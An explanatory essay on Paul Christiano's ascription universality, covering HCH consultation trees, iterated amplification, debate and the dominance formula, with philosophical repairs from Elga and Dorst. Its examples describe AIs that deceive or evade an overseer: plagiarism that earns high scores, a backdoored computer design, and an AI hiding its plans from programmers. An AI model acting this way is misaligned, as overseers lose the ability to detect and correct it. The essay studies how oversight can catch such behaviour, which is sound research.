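# Ascription universality as a test of whether a tree of human consultations knows everything other computations know

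## Trees of human consultations and the problem of a better-informed AI

A question-answering system has ascription universality if, roughly, it knows whatever any comparable computation knows. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want), proposed the definition in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He mainly had in mind HCH, an idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves, which he had described in 2016. Two methods for training AI systems, iterated amplification and debate, take that tree as their ideal of a good answerer, so it matters what the tree can and cannot know.

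### How the tree answers a question

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and both the name and the definition are recursive. In HCH, a person answers a question and may consult a machine, which answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine to consult. Consulting it therefore amounts to asking a copy of herself, who may ask further copies, and so on.

Christiano offered this as a precise way to specify a person's enlightened judgment, which is roughly what she would conclude after far more thought than fits in a lifetime. In an earlier version, which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes, the person spends a few days on the question and can reason, program, run experiments and talk with others. She can also ask an oracle any other question, and it returns her own considered judgment.

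Nobody could run an unlimited tree. A bounded tree has a budget for each question, which limits the total human work (or computation replacing it) used to answer that question. The person at the top uses part of the budget for her own thinking and divides the rest among her subquestions. Each copy of her that answers a subquestion does the same with its smaller share, until the shares are too small to divide.

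*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. In a version with invented figures, Ana has a budget of thirteen hours to choose between tram designs A and B. She keeps one hour and gives copies of herself four hours for each of three questions: which design serves riders better, which costs less over thirty years, and what could go badly wrong with either?

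The copy with the question about cost also keeps an hour for herself and asks three questions, giving each an hour. One copy looks up comparable lines and reports that A would cost $400 million to build and B $300 million. Another estimates upkeep at $5 million a year for A and $12 million for B. A third recommends discounting later costs at 3 percent a year, the rate at which the city borrows. These copies have no hours left to give, so they consult nobody. The copy who asked them adds up the costs. In present money, thirty years of upkeep come to about $98 million for A and $235 million for B, which makes A about $37 million cheaper overall. She sends Ana only that sentence. Ana reads it with the other two reports (B serves riders a little better, but its route floods) and chooses A.

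Ana never saw the upkeep figures, and the copy who estimated them didn't need to know why anyone wanted them. The copies pass value judgments through the tree along with facts. B would have been slightly cheaper at a discount rate of 6 percent, so advice about the rate from a copy two levels down can reverse the report on cost without Ana noticing that there was a choice to make.

The total work in a tree grows quickly with the number of levels. If each person has one day and may ask ten questions, a tree of ten levels contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano has guessed that a tree of about this size could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies of the person can pass each other pointers to other copies as well as plain text, an extension called strong HCH. He conceded that most people are less optimistic. No one can become fluent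 in calculus in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across a great many copies rather than held by any one of them.

### When questions never bottom out

Write H(Q, f) for the answer that the person gives to a question Q when she can consult an answering machine f. HCH is then a machine f such that

f(Q) = H(Q, f) for every question Q.

Mathematicians call such an f a fixed point, meaning that substituting f into the right side of the equation gives f back. An equation of this kind may have one solution, many, or none.

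If every chain of subquestions ends, exactly one machine fits the definition of HCH. The copies at the bottom answer unaided, their answers determine those of the copies just above, and so on to the top. If some chains are endless, many machines may fit, or none. Suppose the person passes every question on unchanged. The equation then reads f(Q) = f(Q), which any machine satisfies. A more worrying case is a text so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it. If the person always consults the machine before she answers, a machine that returns this text to every question fits the definition. If she asks the machine what it will say to Q and then says the opposite, no machine with definite answers fits. Abram Demski has dealt with this last kind of self-reference by treating HCH as a bounded reflective oracle, a machine whose answers may be partly random. *Epistemology of HCH* points out that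 this treatment almost entirely ignores the human.

A budget removes the ambiguity, at least in principle. If each question has a budget, for example a whole number of hours, and each subquestion gets a smaller budget than the question it serves, the tree must end. The answers at a budget of n hours depend only on the person's behaviour and the answers at lower budgets, so the person's behaviour determines every answer. The persuasive text is still a danger, but it can spread only after some copy of the person writes it.

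### Training an AI to imitate the tree

Even a bounded tree is far too expensive to staff, so iterated amplification is meant to train an AI to give the answers the tree would give. Christiano and colleagues introduced this method for tasks that no person can demonstrate or reliably grade, such as setting economic policy, where judging by results would take years.

A person H repeatedly answers questions with the help of several copies of a model X, while X learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict the answers that H and the copies reach together. At first X's contributions are noise, so H effectively works alone, and X learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided. H can then split a slightly harder question into simple ones, give those to X and combine the results. X learns to give these better answers directly, which lets H attempt still harder questions. If X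 imitated perfectly in every round, and H asked X three questions each time, then after ten rounds a single run of X would be equivalent to a tree of 29,524 people.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a more compact formulation. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Training would stop changing M only when M and Amp(M) give the same answers, which is again the equation for HCH. Because training starts from a useless model and builds up from questions that a person can answer alone, there is some reason, though no guarantee, to expect it to approach the solution that a finite tree would give.

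Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph and applying a permutation of 64 elements many times. Applying the permutation 2k times, for example, can be split into applying it k times and then applying it k more times to the result. X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers. For each task, 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the source of the decompositions were enough, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. However, the decompositions came from a hand-written program rather than from people. The results are decent evidence that the loop is stable, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether people can split up the questions that matter.

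X learns only the tree's answers, so it can reach them by different methods, including heuristics that handle a problem as a whole instead of splitting it up as the tree did. This helps make X efficient, but it also means that X may come to rely on knowledge that no copy of H ever wrote down.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a related method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judges which agent said the most true and useful things. The agents train by playing this zero-sum game against each other. Irving et al. hoped that lying in the game would be harder than refuting a lie.

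### An overseer that misses one thing

The overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's output during training. In amplification, the overseer can be more capable than the AI being trained, because it consists of a person together with many copies of that AI. One would expect a more capable overseer to notice when the AI does something bad and give it a lower score.

Christiano gives plagiarism as a counterexample. An AI that is supposed to write original fiction copies from a book. The overseer may be a better critic and know more about nearly everything, but it has never come across this book. It might have to compare the story with every book in existence to find the source, while the AI needed only that one book. So the overseer scores the story highly for originality, and training reinforces the copying.

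The overseer here lacks one fact that the AI has, and being more capable overall does not supply it. Christiano also considers a non-literary case, in which an AI defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer can see every bit that crosses an interface but may learn almost nothing without the AI's understanding of those bits, because a sequence that looks innocuous may cause a great deal of damage.

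An obvious remedy, giving a low score to anything the overseer cannot follow, could put an AI at a disadvantage against rivals without that restriction. Some actions work well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover, and it is plausible that intelligent behaviour depends on many of them. The rule is also hard to state, because practically every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that the overseer does not.

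The overseer needs to know whatever the AI knows. Such an overseer would recognise the stolen passages because the AI that stole them knows where they came from. Christiano uses another example in discussing *Towards formalizing universality*. If an AI designs a computer with a working backdoor for attackers, the overseer would know about the backdoor too.

This is hard for a tree of people because the AI may have gained its knowledge through methods that no person has ever used. The tree can match the AI only if enough people, each doing a manageable piece of the work, can reach the same conclusions. Christiano opens his post by asking whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally impossible for people to understand. If such kinds of reasoning exist, an AI that uses one can know things that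 its overseer never will, however large the tree.

Christiano compares the property he wants with that of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown. The comparison is limited because a tree can run a program without learning what the program's computation reveals. A tree of patient clerks, each carrying out a step or two by hand, could run the plagiarist's program and never learn that it had copied anything. To be universal in Christiano's sense, the tree must gain that knowledge and be able to use it to answer whether the story is original. The formal definition extends this requirement to arbitrary computations, which may have no way of reporting their beliefs, and it rests on whose beliefs an outside assessor would trust.

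Christiano thinks that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal in this sense. He calls the definition preliminary and says he chose its awkward name partly to leave room for better definitions. One question is whether the definition is coherent, so that "knows whatever the computation knows" has a settled meaning even for very odd computations. Another is whether a tree of people could meet it with a budget not hopelessly larger than the computation's own. A third is whether meeting it would be sufficient for the tree to be trusted with a world-altering task, or "pivotal act", which would end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI. Even if the definition is coherent and achievable, it may not be sufficient, because a tree could know everything that comparable computations know and still not know enough.

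## How ascription universality is defined

Christiano's definition compares a question-answering system A, which people want to rely on, with a computation C, which may know something that A doesn't. C can be any program or process, such as a chess engine, a neural network in training or a smaller tree of people. To say that A knows everything C knows, one must first specify what each of them believes, what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another, and how much larger A may be than C.

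### What A believes and what C believes

*Towards formalizing universality* defines what A believes by how A answers questions. Both questions and answers are in a fixed language, such as English with compound terms of any length. For example, if someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes and A answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that is what A believes.

This account suits the purpose because people who use A to oversee an AI can act only on A's output. It would be a poor account of belief in general, since it would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish and treat a liar's statements as his beliefs. A may also have beliefs about matters that the language cannot express. Some of these still show up indirectly, because together with A's other beliefs they have consequences that the language can express.

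Ascribing beliefs to C is harder, since most computations don't answer questions in English. Christiano lists several ways to do it. If C takes questions in some encoding, one can accept its answers as they are, or work out what picture of the world would explain them. If C behaves as though it has a goal, one can ask which beliefs would make that behaviour sensible. For example, if one assumes that a chess program is trying to win, its move in a given position may imply the belief that Black wins a certain line of play, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a gain of one turn).

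One can also look at how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C returns 1 when given 113327 and would have returned 0 if 113327 had been composite. Then there is a sense in which C knows that 113327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, because it depends on what would have happened if arithmetic had been different. Any of these methods can also apply to one part of C. For instance, a routine that arranges data in memory may embody beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

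These procedures are hypothetical and serve only to define the standard for A, which has to compete with the beliefs that every reasonable procedure would ascribe to C. Christiano doesn't try to pick the correct procedure, because he doubts that even the question of what a human really believes has a single answer.

Ascribing beliefs to C this generously adds little to A's task. One could ascribe to an adding machine opinions about what pleases God, but nobody would have reason to trust those opinions, so A could compete with them without effort. C is hard to compete with only where it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate. The word "reasonable" excludes ascription procedures that do the hard work themselves instead of leaving it to C, and Christiano calls it the biggest source of informality in the definition.

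### Why greater accuracy is the wrong test

The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. Christiano writes them as expectations, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼², each of which gives a best estimate for every quantity. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the best estimate for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes.

Christiano points out that the definition of "better informed" can't require 𝔼¹'s estimate of every quantity to be closer to the truth than 𝔼²'s, because that standard is unachievable. Even someone who starts from 𝔼² and learns one more true fact will almost certainly move in the wrong direction on some questions.

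Suppose two forecasters, Una and Dev, estimate the chance that a fair coin has landed heads. Dev sees a signal that is right 70% of the time. Una sees the same signal and a second, independent one that is right 80% of the time. Although Una knows everything Dev knows and more, her estimate is further from the truth than his whenever her second signal is wrong, which happens on one toss in five. Over a hundred tosses, the chance that she is closer every time is about one in five billion.

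Even requiring only that Una be more accurate on average depends on someone supplying the probabilities for that average. Christiano looked for a comparison that avoids this and didn't find one. Comparing how much each side has observed would miss the cases he cares about most, in which two computations draw different inferences from the same data. Comparing what each side knows would require a definition of knowledge or justified belief, and he didn't know how to give one. So he compares 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² from the standpoint of a particular set of beliefs, written 𝔼. The assessor is whoever holds these beliefs.

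### The dominance formula

From the assessor's standpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

X is a bounded quantity, meaning that its value stays within fixed limits. 𝔼¹[X] is the estimate of X under the first set of beliefs. The assessor may not know this estimate in advance, so it has an expectation about it too. Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a statement about the two sets of beliefs, such as "𝔼¹[X] is near 0.4 and 𝔼²[X] is near 0.7", and the vertical bar means "given that".

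The left side is the assessor's estimate of X after hearing the statement. The right side is the assessor's estimate, after hearing the same statement, of 𝔼¹'s estimate of X. Dominance requires the two sides to be equal for every statement. In particular, an assessor who hears 𝔼¹'s estimate must adopt it and keep it regardless of what they then hear about 𝔼².

In the coin example, let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Dev's beliefs are 𝔼² and Una's are 𝔼¹. The shared signal reads heads, so Dev puts the probability of heads at 0.70. Una's second signal reads tails. She starts from even odds and multiplies by 7/3 for the shared signal and by 1/4 for the second, which gives odds of 7 to 12 for heads, or a probability of 0.37.

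The assessor has seen neither signal, but knows which signals Una and Dev have seen and how reliable those signals are. If the assessor learns that Una says 0.37, it should believe 0.37. If it then learns that Dev says 0.70, it should still believe 0.37, because Dev's answer reveals only that the shared signal showed heads, and Una has already taken that into account.

The equation also holds if the assessor hears only Dev's estimate of 0.70. The assessor's estimate of X is then 0.70. Una's second signal has a 62% chance of agreeing with the first, which would put her estimate at 0.90, and a 38% chance of disagreeing, which would put it at 0.37. Her expected estimate is therefore also 0.70. The equation holds for any statement about the two forecasters' beliefs about the coin, because those beliefs depend only on the two signals. Una has seen both, so the assessor can't learn anything about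 the coin from such a statement that she hasn't already used.

Now suppose Dev has a signal of his own, also right 70% of the time, which Una has not seen. It reads heads. Una's two signals read as before, so she still says 0.37 and he still says 0.70. This time the assessor should combine three independent signals. The odds of heads are 7/3 × 7/3 × 1/4, or 49 to 36, so the probability of heads is 0.58. Una's estimate is 0.37, so dominance fails.

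Una is still the better forecaster, since her estimate leans the right way on 80% of tosses and his on 70%. But she doesn't dominate him, because he has information that she lacks. The overseer who had never come across the plagiarised book was in Una's position.

Equivalently, the formula requires the assessor to expect an error, X − 𝔼¹[X], of zero, whatever the assessor has learned about 𝔼¹ and 𝔼². In the second version of the coin example, the assessor expects Una's estimate to be too low by 0.21, so the condition fails. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes a similar property. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. Dominance requires this even when you also know what a rival believes.

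Signals make the arithmetic easy, but the formula applies equally to conclusions that a computation reaches by reasoning. An assessor who can't tell whether 113327 is prime will learn something from the output of a program that tests for primes. To dominate that program, A must also run the test or find the answer another way.

### Luck, selection and hard-coded answers

Dominance rules out any advantage of C over A that the assessor had reason to expect. If A dominates C, and C proposes a design that exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain activities, then A knows about the flaw as well. C can still be right where A is wrong. Christiano concedes that C will sometimes "get 'epistemically lucky'", for example by making an assumption that A regards as silly but that turns out to be true.

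Lucky predictions are harder to deal with when someone selects for them. If 1,024 programs each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them must be right about all ten. Beforehand, the assessor has no reason to trust that program more than the others, so it is easy to dominate. But if someone watches the tosses and then picks the successful program, the choice carries information about how the coins fell. Christiano handles this by letting C be the whole process, including the selection, and requiring A to dominate that.

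For the same reason, dominance depends on both what a computation believes and how it arrived at those beliefs. Two computations might give identical estimates, one because it calculated them and the other because someone hard-coded them. The assessor may trust the first and not the second, even if the estimates happen to be good. For example, a program that prints 0.37 on every toss does not dominate Dev, even though it agrees exactly with Una on some tosses.

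### What the assessor may be told

Christiano describes a "nice" property only roughly, as one that is simple to define and "open in the product topology". The second condition treats 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² as infinite tables of numbers, with an entry for every quantity. A property of these tables is open if, whenever it holds, you can confirm it by knowing finitely many entries, each to within some margin.

The statement "𝔼¹'s estimate of X is between 0.36 and 0.38" is open in this sense. So is "𝔼¹ and 𝔼² differ by more than 0.1 on some question", because if it is true, the two estimates for one such question prove it. "𝔼¹'s estimate of X is exactly 0.37" is not open, because no finite number of decimal places could confirm it. "𝔼¹ and 𝔼² give the same estimate for every question" is not open either, because confirming it would take infinitely many entries.

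The continuity condition matters little in practice, since any report a person could check against the tables would be finite and approximate anyway. Christiano imposes it because X may itself concern the values 𝔼¹ or 𝔼² will assign, which invites the same kind of paradox as asking HCH to contradict its own answer. He regards the condition as the minimum that could plausibly avoid such paradoxes, and he isn't sure the formula is exactly right even with it. Another awkward consequence of the formula is that an assessor who knows any fact 𝔼¹ lacks cannot regard 𝔼¹ as dominant.

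### Letting A grow with C

No fixed A could dominate every computation, because computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of systems, A[·], with one member A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C]'s stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to C. Universality is always relative to a particular assessor and language.

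In the idealised version of the definition, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so two computations of equal complexity get the same A. This A has perfect search but does not inspect C. In the practical version, search is limited, but A may use C itself as a hint. For instance, if C is a neural network in training, the people in a tree might consult its training examples and use interpretability tools, which help to work out what a network's internal activity represents.

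In the plagiarism case, a perfect search for the most useful advice about a story could return the title and page of its source, and a person could then compare the two passages in a few minutes. The effort of reading every other book would not count against the idealised A. But a practical A has to find the book with ordinary effort, and its best chance may be to examine the AI for traces of what it copied.

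Christiano doesn't expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. The problem then splits into whether the method would work with perfect search and whether access to C can make up for imperfect search. In 2019 he thought none of the systems he had suggested would plausibly solve the second part without further mechanisms. He preferred to work on the idealised version first, to understand what universality requires without also having to deal with algorithmic difficulties.

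Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. When a reader pressed him to be more definite, he gave one target that uses max-HCH, a variant of the tree that relies on perfect optimisation. Max-HCH with budget kn should dominate max-HCH with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. In another target, only the larger tree has perfect search, and HCH with budget kn and a well-chosen piece of advice should dominate HCH with budget n and no advice.

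The number k is the blow-up factor, and it matters that k stays constant as n grows. If k is 5, a tree with 5,000 hours of work dominates one with 1,000 hours, and a tree with five million hours dominates one with a million. If the hours needed to dominate a tree instead grew as the square of that tree's hours, dominating the same two trees would take a million hours and a trillion hours.

A constant factor also keeps repeated oversight feasible. A[C] is itself a computation, so one can look for a system A[A[C]] that dominates it, and Christiano hopes this system will not be much larger than A[C]. With k at 5, dominating the 5,000-hour tree takes 25,000 hours, compared with a trillion hours if each step squared the size.

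These targets are weak in that a k of one million would satisfy them, though a k that large would be useless in practice. They also compare trees with other trees, so both budgets are in the same unit. Extending them to arbitrary programs would require a way to compare machine steps with hours of human thought.

### Hubinger's variant

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave a different definition in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019). He calls a system ascription universal if, given what we currently know, its explicit beliefs contain as much information as the beliefs we could ascribe to it in any other way. An AI that is trying to deceive its programmers fails this test, because they could learn something from its internal workings that they couldn't learn from its statements.

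Hubinger's version compares a system with itself, so it measures something like honesty or transparency, whereas Christiano's compares A with another computation and measures how well informed A is. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, a forum question from October 2019, illustrates the difference with a streetlight that comes on automatically in the dark. The obvious ascription is that the streetlight believes it is dark outside when the lamp is on and light outside when the lamp is off. No other ascription seems to contain more information, so the streetlight passes Hubinger's test, even though it would be useless for overseeing an AI.

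A system could also dominate C and fail Hubinger's test, for instance by answering truthfully about everything C knows while hiding its own plans. The questioner's best guess was that Hubinger's definition describes the computation being dominated, not the one dominating it. If C's explicit beliefs contain everything that anyone could infer from C, an overseer who understands those beliefs may have all it needs to dominate C.

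Christiano replied to Hubinger that the variant was probably a better approach in the long run, although a little harder to use in his own arguments. He expected the right definition to serve both for overseeing an AI that knows things its overseer might miss and for keeping HCH itself secure. He added that Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a property similar to Hubinger's "belief closure".

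### A definition that is still an open problem

Christiano's post is better read as posing an open problem than as presenting a finished definition. The problem is to find a precise sense in which one system understands everything that another computation understands. Ascription universality is a partial solution, and its dominance formula needs more than a proof that HCH satisfies it. A reasonable ascription is left undefined, a nice property is defined only roughly, and whether a system counts as universal depends on the choice of assessor. Christiano expected the right definition to depend closely on how people want to use it, and recommended refining it alongside the applications.

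A counterexample to the formula is therefore not always a counterexample to the idea behind it. If Una fails to count as better informed than Dev merely because the assessor has a private fact about something else, a better formula would fix the problem. But changing the formula won't help if there are computations whose knowledge no tree of people could acquire at any reasonable budget.

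## A fact that only the person judging knows, and whose trust should count

If an assessor has just thought of a random number, no system that lacks the number can dominate anything from that assessor's standpoint. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* raised this case. In the simplest version, the number is a single bit, Y, and the assessor knows that Y is 1. A has no information about Y, so it assigns probability 0.5 to Y being 1. If X is Y, the assessor estimates X as 1 but expects A to estimate it as 0.5, so the two sides of the dominance formula differ. This is true whatever C is, so A fails to dominate even a program that does nothing.

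### A repair and its counterexample

The commenter suggested replacing the formula with

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

This equation holds if, once the assessor has heard A's estimate, learning more about A or C wouldn't change the assessor's mind about X. The assessor doesn't have to adopt the estimate. The private bit no longer causes a problem, because both sides equal 1. The equation still rejects Una when Dev has a signal of his own, because an assessor who has heard her estimate of 0.37 moves to 0.58 on hearing his 0.70.

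Christiano replied with a counterexample, X = Z[Y], in which the private bit selects one of two quantities that A knows and the assessor doesn't. Suppose the assessor has secretly picked position 1 from two chess positions, numbered 0 and 1, and X is 1 if White wins the chosen position with best play. The assessor can't analyse chess, so gives White an even chance in each position independently. A and C have both worked out that White wins position 1 but not position 0. A doesn't know which position the assessor picked, so its estimate of X is 0.5.

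On hearing 0.5, the assessor can infer that White wins exactly one of the positions, but not which, so their estimate of X is also 0.5. They then hear that C gives White a 99% chance in position 1, and their estimate rises to about 0.99. The repaired equation fails, although C knows nothing about chess that A doesn't. A could not give this answer because it depends on the assessor's private fact as well as A's knowledge of the two positions.

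Philosophers have a better repair for cases like this, developed for advice between people. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) treats a weather forecaster as an expert, in a sense he adapts from Haim Gaifman, which means that he adopts her probability of rain as his own. Then he supposes that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. When she puts the chance of rain at 5%, he should no longer copy her, but he should still use her judgment by adopting the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru.

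Applied to dominance, this means comparing the assessor's estimate with A's estimate given K, where K is whatever the assessor knows and A doesn't:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X | K] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Given that Y is 1, A's estimate of the private bit is 1, and its estimate of X in the chess case is its estimate for position 1, so both counterexamples disappear. One can ask a tree of people the conditional question in ordinary English: "If the assessor picked position 1, does White win?"

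This works for a single bit because a bit is easy to state. Nobody can write out everything they know, and much of it is skill rather than facts. An experienced editor may be able to tell from ten pages that a memoir is invented without being able to explain how she can tell. She could not write down a K that would give A that ability.

### Who has to be convinced

Christiano's formula as it stands requires A to know everything the assessor knows, so two people with different knowledge can disagree about whether the same system is universal. For example, he says that a debate he judges may be universal from his standpoint, but a debate Alice judges cannot be unless he believes that she knows everything he knows.

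For an ordinary product this may be acceptable. If Google's engineers build an AI and find it universal, it follows that they believe it serves the user's interests reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree, as with anything else the engineers build. The engineers can reduce the disagreement by having the AI defer to the user's beliefs where these differ from their own, but Christiano notes that such evaluations eventually have to rest on someone's view.

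The dependence is a bigger problem when people redesign the tree. Christiano wants to show each person in it only small inputs, for security. The editor who needs ten pages to spot an invented memoir would then see only a sentence or two at a time, so the tree would lose that ability. Since the rest of us still have such abilities, the tree is not universal from our point of view, even if we have no particular reason to think the missing abilities matter.

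Philosophers faced the same difficulty in asking how far people should trust their future selves. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, as Briggs puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, says roughly that your credence in a proposition now should equal the credence you expect to have later. This is the dominance formula with your later self as 𝔼¹ and no information about anyone's beliefs. The principle fails when people expect to forget things. Elga's example is Joe, who ate sushi for breakfast today and expects to have no idea in a year what he ate. That shouldn't make him doubt now that he ate sushi. Elga's answer is again to defer to what the later Joe would believe if he had today's memories, while Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a separate backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. A tree of people who see only small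 inputs is like Joe a year later, except that nobody can give it the missing information.

### Letting a less informed assessor judge

Christiano's fallback is to judge such a tree from an equally impoverished standpoint, and then argue that this standpoint is good enough for us to feel safe. He saw that this risks begging the question, since someone has to decide what counts as good enough. Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, thought this was a large gap in the argument. He objected that a sensible default is to distrust a standpoint based on less knowledge than your own, and that Christiano had given no reason to do otherwise. If an impoverished assessor expects that C won't trick A, the assessor may be right, or may be too ignorant to tell that C will.

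Christiano replied that you should be pretty happy if someone convinces you that, without knowing much chemistry, you would expect a certain AI to turn out well. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist could have foreseen, but on the whole you should expect not to have a safety problem. He also conceded that a good definition would never produce such a roundabout conclusion. Its one attraction is that any proof of a statement like "I expect running this AI to be good" will probably have to assume the standpoint of someone who knows less than a real person does, because no proof could include everything a person knows.

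The reply is stronger than it looks, because an assessor who knows no chemistry can still have reason to trust a computation that has learned some. Suppose C has learned from the accident records of a thousand factories that two cleaning fluids give off a poisonous gas when mixed. An assessor who knows that C has predicted past accidents well will take the danger seriously after hearing C's estimate. So A must also know about the gas to dominate C.

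The protection fails if C reached its conclusion from a theory that has no track record and only a chemist would recognise as sound. The ignorant assessor would give C's estimate little weight, so A could miss the danger and still count as dominant, although a chemist would see that A had missed something. A suitable assessor may therefore lack many facts but must keep good standards for deciding which computations to believe. This narrows Wei Dai's objection but doesn't fully answer it, because only someone with the fuller knowledge can check that the standards are intact.

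### Questions about A's own answers

An overseer will sometimes need to ask about A itself, such as whether a certain design would deceive it. Such questions can make the formula contradict itself. For example, let X be 1 if A's estimate of X is below one half and 0 otherwise, and suppose the assessor knows this rule.

If the assessor hears that A's estimate of X is below one half, X is certainly 1, so the two sides of the formula differ. A can therefore be dominant only if the assessor is certain never to hear this. But then A's estimate must be at least one half, which makes X certainly 0, and the two sides differ again. If the formula covers this X, no system can dominate anything, however well informed it is.

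Allowing only open statements for Φ doesn't solve the problem. "A's estimate is below one half" is already open, since a precise enough reading would confirm it, and the second half of the argument uses no statement at all. X must also depend continuously on A's estimate. Suppose X is 1 when the estimate is 0.49 or less, 0 when it is 0.51 or more, and falls in a straight line between them. An estimate of exactly 0.5 then makes X equal to 0.5, so A can be right and the assessor can agree. The same is true of any continuous rule that takes estimates between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 1, because some estimate must equal the value it produces.

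We can restore the original yes-or-no question if A's answers are slightly random. If A's estimate is equally likely to be 0.499 or 0.501, X is 1 half the time. For an assessor who can read the estimate only to the nearest hundredth, the best estimate of X is 0.5, which is also what they expect A's estimate to be. Reading it to the nearest thousandth would bring the contradiction back. So the assessor's reading must be too coarse to reveal the random variation in A's estimate, which is a stronger condition than openness.

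A bounded system can fail even on a question that involves no paradox. Suppose we ask A whether it would give most of a thousand hard questions a probability above one half. Each question would use up A's whole budget, so A can't work through them all, and suppose it says 0.9. An assessor who learns all thousand answers can count them and be certain that most are above one half. The formula then compares 1 with 0.9, and A fails because it didn't know what it would have said, even though C played no part.

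### Whether weaker trust would do

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert "modest" if the expert is less than certain of being the expert. Formally, a modest expert isn't sure what probabilities the expert has, and a system that can't predict its own answers fits that definition. Under Reflection, in the form the paper uses, you adopt an expert's opinions once you learn what they are. This is impossible with a modest expert, because if the expert is only 70% sure of being the expert, you can't both learn that this is the expert and be only 70% sure of it.

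Under New Reflection, the popular remedy, when you learn what the expert's opinions are, you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning the same thing. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose you give even odds to two possibilities, a and b, and whichever is true, the expert gives it a probability of only 0.2. An expert who learned what their own opinions were would know which possibility was true, so the case satisfies New Reflection. But anyone who bet according to the expert's actual opinions would lose every time.

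The commenter's repair has the same flaw. When the assessor hears that the expert assigns a probability of 0.2 to a, the assessor learns that a is true. No further information about anyone's beliefs can change that, so the repaired equation holds. But the equation only tests whether A's answers contain the information. An overseer who takes those answers at face value also needs A to rate true statements as more likely than false ones.

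Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather have the expert's probabilities settle it than your own. They prove that, with finitely many possibilities, this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. In the notation of the dominance formula, with the expert as 𝔼¹, it says that

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own should be at least t too, but it needn't match the expert's. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided one counts a wide range of measures as reasonable.

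This is much looser than dominance, as an underconfident expert shows. You again give even odds to a and b, but now the expert gives a 0.9 if a is true and gives b 0.8 if b is true. You would gladly let this expert place your bets. Yet dominance fails even before you hear anything, because your probability for a is 0.5 and you expect the expert's to be 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. If people only want to act on A's answers, it seems too strict to reject A for this.

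However, a system that lacks the private bit still fails under Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues show that if you totally trust an expert, your opinions must be an average of those the expert might have. So if you are certain that Y is 1, every version of the expert you consider possible must be certain of it too. Otherwise you would be letting the expert make decisions you could make better yourself. For example, A thinks Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it would accept a bet that wins $3 if Y is 0 and loses $2 if Y is 1, but you know the bet will lose.

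Nor does Total Trust mention a rival. The assessor totally trusts Una about the coin even when Dev has a signal that she hasn't seen, because her estimates beat the assessor's own guess of one half. An overseer could likewise earn Total Trust and still never have come across the plagiarised book. To be useful for oversight, the condition would have to hold whatever the assessor learns about C:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t, Φ(𝔼²)] ≥ t.

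This would reject Una when Dev has his own signal, because she gives tails 0.63 while an assessor who has also heard from Dev gives it only 0.42. It would still allow an overseer to be somewhat underconfident and would support the comparison that training relies on. If A rates one action at least as highly as another, the assessor must agree, even after learning that the AI preferred the first. This weaker target looks more realistic for a tree of people than exact equality.

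Dorst and colleagues also discuss local deference, which is trust on some questions but not others. You may trust a forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. An assessor could trust A locally about the two chess positions, then use the private fact to pick the relevant answer. This works only if the private fact can be applied at the end. If copies of a person deep in the tree need the editor's ability to recognize an invented story before they can do their own work, the assessor can't add it afterwards.

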